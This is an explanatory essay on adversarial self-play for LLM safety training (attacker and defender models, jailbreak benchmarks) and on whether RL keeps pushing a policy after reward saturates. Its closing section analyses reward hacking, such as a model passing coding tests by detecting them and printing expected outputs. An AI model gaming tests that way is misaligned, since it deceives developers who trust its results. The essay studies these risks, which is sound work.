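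Outside tests give a better idea of how safe the defender was. Liu, Jiang and colleagues compared self-play with training the defender alone on a fixed set of requests. In training, the defender-only version reached near-perfect harmlessness sooner and scored higher on refusals. The next table shows results for the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Both trained versions also practised ordinary helpful answers to preserve conversational ability.

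| Outside test | Before training | Fixed requests | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies, WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| Harmful replies, WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| Harmful replies, HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| Harmful replies, DAN | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Answers to harmless requests that look harmful | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |

The harmful requests in these tests were disguised or adversarial. Training by self-play did better than training on fixed requests on three of the four tests and about equally well on the fourth, though it made the model slightly worse at answering harmless requests. Judged by the training curves alone, the version trained on fixed requests would have looked better.

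The defender's win rate near 100 percent also greatly overstated its safety against attackers other than the one it trained against. Liu, Jiang and colleagues trained five models with Self-RedTeam, and these models still gave harmful replies to between 21 and 54 percent of WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests.

Training an attacker alone against a fixed defender produced a different misleading score. The attacker kept a high success rate, but only about 60 percent of its rewritten requests still matched the original intent. It also used one tactic in 86 percent of its attacks, whereas no tactic made up more than 30 percent of the self-play attacker's attacks.

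The defender also improved in tests scored by other judges, including GPT-4o. A version trained with one judge did better on most measures when a different judge evaluated it. These results count against the possibility that the defender only learned to get high scores from the model that judged it in training, without becoming safer.

### Separate attackers and defenders

Later projects differ on whether the two roles should share a network. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) uses a single network for both. A judge rates each reply from 1 to 5 for harm and converts the rating into rewards, so that one role gains what the other loses. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* uses separate networks and argues that the two roles' aims differ but are not completely opposed.

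In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) also train two models, an attacker and a defender, updating one while the other stays frozen and then swapping. They used 320 prompts to test attackers from several stages of training against defenders from several stages, in a grid like those used to look for progress in simulated evolution. The attacker improved early on, the defender quickly adapted, and the results then levelled off.

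Wen and colleagues interpret this as an equilibrium. The attacker may instead have reached the limit of its ability to find new attacks, which they also report depends heavily on its initial training and size. Training a new attacker against the frozen defender would help distinguish the two explanations.

On outside tests, MAGIC cut the share of WildGuardTest's disguised requests that drew harmful replies from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 36.5 to 2.3 percent. With Self-RedTeam, the share was 25.5 percent. However, the model that judged this comparison had also supplied MAGIC's training rewards, while a different model had supplied Self-RedTeam's. When GPT-4o judged replies to unmodified HarmBench requests, the gap was smaller, with harmful reply rates of 19.4 percent for Self-RedTeam and 13.4 percent for MAGIC, down from 25.6 percent before training.

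Wen and colleagues also trained a defender against a frozen attacker. It gave harmful replies 12.7 percent of the time on WildJailbreak, compared with 19.8 percent for the defender trained against a learning attacker. But it answered only 81 percent of the harmless requests in XSTest, while the other defender answered 94.5 percent. In this experiment, the learning attacker helped by reducing needless refusals, whereas in Self-RedTeam it mainly made the defender more resistant to harmful requests. The two experiments used different starting attackers and different comparisons, so we can't tell from them how much a learning attacker helps.

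Keeping the two sides matched is also harder than in self-play, because their roles are unequal. Goodfellow and colleagues had to coordinate the training of their two networks, since a generator that gets too far ahead of its discriminator may collapse to producing only a few images. Early in training the problem is the reverse, because a discriminator that easily rejects every generated image gives the generator very little gradient.

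Language models have the same difficulty. Wen and colleagues found that an ordinary model often refused to play the attacker, so they first trained it on examples. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) similarly first trains the attacker on a graded course, to prevent the defender from dominating. If the defender wins nearly every game, the rewards hardly vary and both sides have little to learn from, even if other attackers could still defeat the defender.

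## Whether the lesson carries over to a reward that has reached its maximum

Developers often train language models on fixed sets of mathematics or coding problems, with no opponent. The reward then tends to climb towards its maximum and stay there. It is tempting to apply the lesson of self-play to such a run, with an argument like this:

1. Self-play agents can improve enormously while their training reward is flat.
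2. So a flat training reward is not, in general, evidence that optimization has stopped.
3. So a system whose reward has saturated may still be under training pressure, meaning that training keeps pushing its policy in some direction.

AlphaGo Zero and OpenAI Five showed that an agent can grow stronger in self-play while its win rate stays flat. It follows that a flat reward doesn't always mean learning has stopped, though it could still be good evidence of that on some kinds of task. In self-play, the win rate stays flat because the opponent improves too, and this explanation doesn't apply to a reward that has reached its maximum. The claim that a model may keep improving after its reward saturates is weak enough to be hard to deny, but self-play gives it very little support, so the evidence has to come from saturated tasks themselves.

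### Why a saturated reward is different

The reward in self-play is flat because the opponent keeps improving, whereas a saturated reward on a fixed task is flat because there is little or nothing left to gain.

In the earlier notation, the self-play chart shows f(θ, θ), which is always zero, while the algorithm follows ∂₁f, which can be large. On a fixed task, the chart shows the expected reward J(θ), and the algorithm follows the gradient of that same function. If J is at its maximum, no small change to θ can raise it, so its gradient is zero. If J is 0.99 out of a possible 1, further training can raise it by at most 0.01.

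GRPO, the method that compares a group of sampled answers to the same problem, makes the difference easy to calculate. Each answer's advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose the model writes eight answers, each worth 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If all eight are correct, the mean reward is 1 and each reward's difference from it is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so programs add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero. Every advantage is then zero, and the rewards contribute nothing to the policy update.

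If seven are correct, the mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is √(0.875 × 0.125), or about 0.331. The advantages are

correct answer: (1 − 0.875) / 0.331 ≈ +0.38

wrong answer: (0 − 0.875) / 0.331 ≈ −2.65.

Training makes the wrong answer much less probable and each correct one slightly more probable.

How often this happens depends on the model's success rate, p. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) shows how inefficient it is to wait for a mixed group, using a formula for the average number of answers a model must write to get at least one correct and one wrong, 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1.

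| Success rate | Groups of eight with both correct and wrong answers | Average number of answers needed to get both |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 3 |
| 90% | 57% | 10 |
| 99% | 8% | 100 |
| 99.9% | 0.8% | 1,000 |

The learning signal therefore fades as the reward saturates.

### Why DAPO discards uniform groups

*DAPO* (2025) describes a GRPO-based training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. The system discards every problem on which the model's answers are all correct or all wrong, because identical rewards give every answer an advantage of zero.

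These groups do some harm if they stay in the batch. The system trains on 512 problems at a time, with 16 answers to each. If the model gets 300 problems right every time, only the other 212 can contribute to the gradient, which becomes smaller and noisier. The share of problems with only correct answers kept rising during training, so the developers had the system draw new problems until the batch was full of groups with both right and wrong answers. Adding this step to their other changes raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50 percent.

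Later work is less positive about the filter. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) agrees that it contributed more than DAPO's other three main techniques, but calculates that on hard problems it strengthens the push away from wrong answers more than the push towards the rare correct ones. In the experiments in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), the filter hindered further improvement after accuracy peaked at around step 75. These criticisms concern the filter's practical drawbacks and do not undermine the zero-advantage calculation.

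The filter can also change what a flat curve means. If a developer averages the reward only over the groups the filter keeps, the share of correct answers can never exceed 15 out of 16, even if the model solves nearly every problem. The curve could then level off below the maximum reward while the model kept improving, much as a solver's success rate can stay near half when a setter adjusts the difficulty.

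### What rare failures can teach

A model that is right 99 percent of the time still makes mistakes, and a group of answers that includes both right and wrong ones still has a gradient. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model learns from such mistakes. They had a 1.5-billion-parameter model answer each of 7,500 mathematics problems 128 times, then selected the 2,147 problems it got right between 121 and 127 times.

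Ordinary training on these problems barely changed the model's average score on five benchmarks, which went from 40.6 to 40.7 percent. The gradient was not zero, though, because at those success rates between 12 and 59 percent of groups of 16 answers would contain a mistake at the start of training.

Kim and colleagues then took one wrong answer to each problem, kept only its opening, and had the model continue from there. They chose the length of the opening so that the model reached the correct answer about half the time. Training on these partial answers raised the average to 44.5 percent, while training on an equal number of new medium-difficulty problems raised it to 44.0 percent. When progress levelled off, they collected fresh mistakes from the improved model, and its scores rose again.

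Kim and colleagues conclude that saturated problems still contain useful failures, but that ordinary sampling rarely reaches them. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) supports this with a different method, which adds plausible wrong answers to groups that would otherwise be all correct. It reports better average scores for three models.

Both methods work by changing the task so that the rewards vary again. Starting from partial wrong answers also recreates two features of self-play, a success rate near one half and a challenge that developers can renew as the model improves. But neither result shows that a saturated run keeps learning without such changes.

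### Other sources of pressure

GRPO often optimizes more than the reward. Many systems add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model before this training. If the policy has moved away, this penalty can pull it back even when every answer is correct. Some systems also add an entropy bonus, which favours varied output. DAPO leaves out the reference penalty because its developers expect a reasoning model to move far from its starting point. What still changes the policy once the reward reaches its maximum therefore depends on the system.

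A length penalty can produce a strong gradient at 100 percent accuracy. DAPO deducts reward from answers longer than 16,384 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the deduction reaches a full point at 20,480. If a model gives eight correct answers and one is 18,432 tokens long, that answer loses half a point. Its advantage is −2.65 and the others' is +0.38, the same as if the long answer had been wrong. The length penalty is smaller than the penalty for a wrong answer, but dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference. DAPO's filter would discard this group because all eight answers are correct, regardless of their length. A system without the filter would learn from the group while its accuracy stayed at 100 percent.

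The policy can also change in a direction that serves no part of the objective. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues gave learning algorithms a choice between two actions with the same average reward, so the expected reward stayed flat however the policy changed. A standard policy-gradient method behaved as expected, but GRPO drifted towards whichever action the starting model was more likely to choose.

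Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, found a similar narrowing in a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model. Between the 5th and 20th epochs, its single-attempt success rate on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent. Chen and colleagues explain that training kept reinforcing the correct solutions the model already found most often, at the expense of rarer ones.

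That run shows that a policy can keep changing, and in one respect get worse, while the usual test score stays flat. It doesn't show what happens once the training reward has reached its maximum, because the success rate on the training problems was still rising, from 69 to 77 percent.

### Training on one example

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran the closest thing to a direct test in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, on a single problem. At each step, the model wrote 1,024 answers to it, in 128 groups of eight.

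The training problem was about wind pressure on a sail in one run and about a circle and a line in another. In both runs, accuracy on that problem levelled off near 100 percent before step 100. The average score on six mathematics benchmarks then rose by 3.4 percentage points between steps 100 and 1,540 in the sail run, and by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000 in the circle run. Wang and colleagues call this later improvement "post-saturation generalization".

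Over the whole circle run, the average rose from 17.6 to 35.7 percent, almost as high as the 35.9 percent the model reached after training on 1,209 problems. In the run on 1,209 problems, by contrast, training accuracy was still rising after 2,000 steps, but test scores had not improved much since step 1,000.

The policy kept changing after the reward reached its maximum. Late in the sail run, the model's answers to the training problem turned into long multilingual gibberish with the correct calculation mixed in, but they still earned the reward. Its answers to test problems remained readable, and it scored 74 percent on MATH500, a set of 500 such problems.

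Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining gradient to occasional mistakes. Their training includes an entropy bonus, and the variety it encourages keeps accuracy slightly below 100 percent. At 99.9 percent, a step of 1,024 answers contains about one mistake. That wrong answer has an advantage of −2.65, while the rewards in the other 127 of the 128 groups have no effect. The researchers also recorded the policy-gradient part of the loss, which stayed above zero after step 100.

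The entropy bonus seems to have mattered a good deal. Without it, the model improved little after about step 150. Adding it raised the average test score by 2.3 points, and making the sampled answers more random added another 0.8. Wang and colleagues hypothesise that the bonus leads the model to try new ways of reasoning, while the training problem penalises any that stop it from getting the right answer.

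Much of the total gain had little to do with learning mathematics. The entropy bonus without any reward raised the MATH500 score from 36.0 to 63.4 percent in 20 steps. Rewarding the model only for putting its final answer in the required format raised it to about 65 percent. However, format is a poor explanation for the gains after saturation. At step 60 of the sail run, 97 percent of the model's MATH500 answers already used the format, yet accuracy rose from 69.8 percent at that step to 74.0 percent at step 1,860. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so this rise is only modest evidence by itself. The 9.9-point rise in the circle run is stronger evidence, though some of the six benchmarks have only 30 questions.

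### Later challenges to the one-example result

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares gains before and after saturation in models trained on eight problems. It counts a run as saturated once the reward reaches 99 percent of the run's highest value. The table shows some of the results, in percentage points.

| Model | Training problems | Test | Gain before saturation | Further gain after saturation |
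|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Mathematics | MATH500 | 29.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Mathematics | MATH500 | 32.1 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Graph puzzles | Quantum Lock | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | Graph puzzles | Quantum Lock | 10.1 | 7.1 |

In mathematics, nearly all the improvement came before saturation. The later gains are probably even smaller than they look, because Rahman and colleagues took the best score from any point after saturation. But the later gains were larger on Quantum Lock, a puzzle test.

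The two studies conflict less than they seem to. When Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on eight problems, its reward did not saturate until step 302, so some of the learning that Wang and colleagues saw after saturation may have happened before saturation in this run. The training objective that Rahman and colleagues give also has no entropy bonus, and Wang and colleagues saw little late improvement without one. Together, the experiments suggest that learning after saturation is possible but often slight, and that it depends on the other terms in the loss.

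In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested where one-example training works. They trained two models for 300 steps on either one of three single examples or a full set of problems.

| Model and test | Before training | One example | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 40.8% | 58.7–65.2% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic logic puzzles | 1.5% | 0.8–2.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH500 | 32.5% | 30.3–33.1% | 38.6% |

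Training on one example helped Qwen with mathematics, where the model was already fairly strong, but not with most kinds of logic puzzle. Wu and colleagues conclude that this training mainly brings out abilities a model already has. Their runs were too short to show whether gains like those in the circle run would appear after step 500, but their results make it less likely that a saturated task can teach a model something entirely new.

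### What follows for badly specified goals

The argument matters for safety because rewards often don't match exactly what developers want. Suppose a developer rewards a model for writing programs that pass a set of tests. A program might pass by detecting the tests and printing the expected output. The worry is that continued training pushes a model towards such extreme solutions, even after its reward has levelled off.

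The post *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* makes a closely related argument about a hypothetical AI with a brain-like design, in which a learning algorithm keeps adjusting what the system wants to fit the reward more closely. Other things being equal, the longer this learning goes on, the more likely the system is to exploit errors and edge cases in the reward function. The post discusses switching off this learning after a set time, but describes that option as too crude to work.

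A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, co-written by Westover and Khandelwal, argues that when developers modify a system many times, random drift has a similar effect to "adding a tiny loss term to incentivize misalignment". The post compares this drift with reinforcement learning, which it predicts will eventually find the flaws in any fixed reward model.

*The goal-guarding hypothesis* imagines a person who stacks bricks for a million years while a machine adjusts their brain to make them better at it. The essay argues that the machine could plausibly change the person's values even if they always stacked as well as they could. *Superintelligence's goals are likely to be random* argues instead that selecting for reward would put "zero optimization pressure" on a sufficiently capable agent's long-term goals, because the agent could earn a high reward whatever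 those goals were.

These writers argue from how learning algorithms work, not from self-play. Self-play supports their claim that strong pressure can persist when the reward chart doesn't show it, but not that this pressure favours exploiting flaws in the reward. The pressure in self-play favours whatever beats the current opponent. That can include exploiting a bug, as when the hide-and-seek seekers learned to ride on boxes, but they learned to do so because it earned them more reward than their alternatives.

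On a saturated task, a trick has to meet the same condition before the reward favours it. Suppose a model's honest programs always pass the tests. A program that cheats also earns a reward of 1, so every advantage in the group is zero and the reward doesn't favour cheating. Now suppose that honest programs pass 99 percent of the time and cheating always works. In a group of eight with one failed honest program, each program that passes gets an advantage of +0.38, whether it cheats or not, and the failed one gets −2.65. Over many groups, this slightly favours cheating, because only honest programs fail. The pressure comes from a difference of only one percentage point and would be nearly invisible on a chart at 99 percent.

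The pressure to cheat would be stronger on hard problems, where honest programs fail more often and the reward has more room to rise. If the reward has reached its maximum because honest solutions work, there is little to gain from cheating. But the reward can also reach its maximum because the model has already learned to cheat. In Pu and colleagues' experiments, for example, models earned nearly the maximum reward by giving the same wrong answer every time.

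The model must also try a trick before training can reinforce it. In a simulated world of rules and tools, *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) found that whether a model learned a new action depended on how many groups of attempts were likely to include a successful use of it. If a model cheats once in a million answers and writes 1,024 answers per step, it will cheat about once in a thousand steps. A longer run gives it more chances to cheat, so there is good reason to keep watching a run after the reward has levelled off.

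Other parts of the loss can affect whether the model learns honest or dishonest solutions when both earn the same reward. A length penalty would favour cheating if cheating programs are shorter. Oertell and colleagues found that GRPO drifts towards whatever the model already does most, which would discourage cheating if it is rare and reinforce it if it is common.
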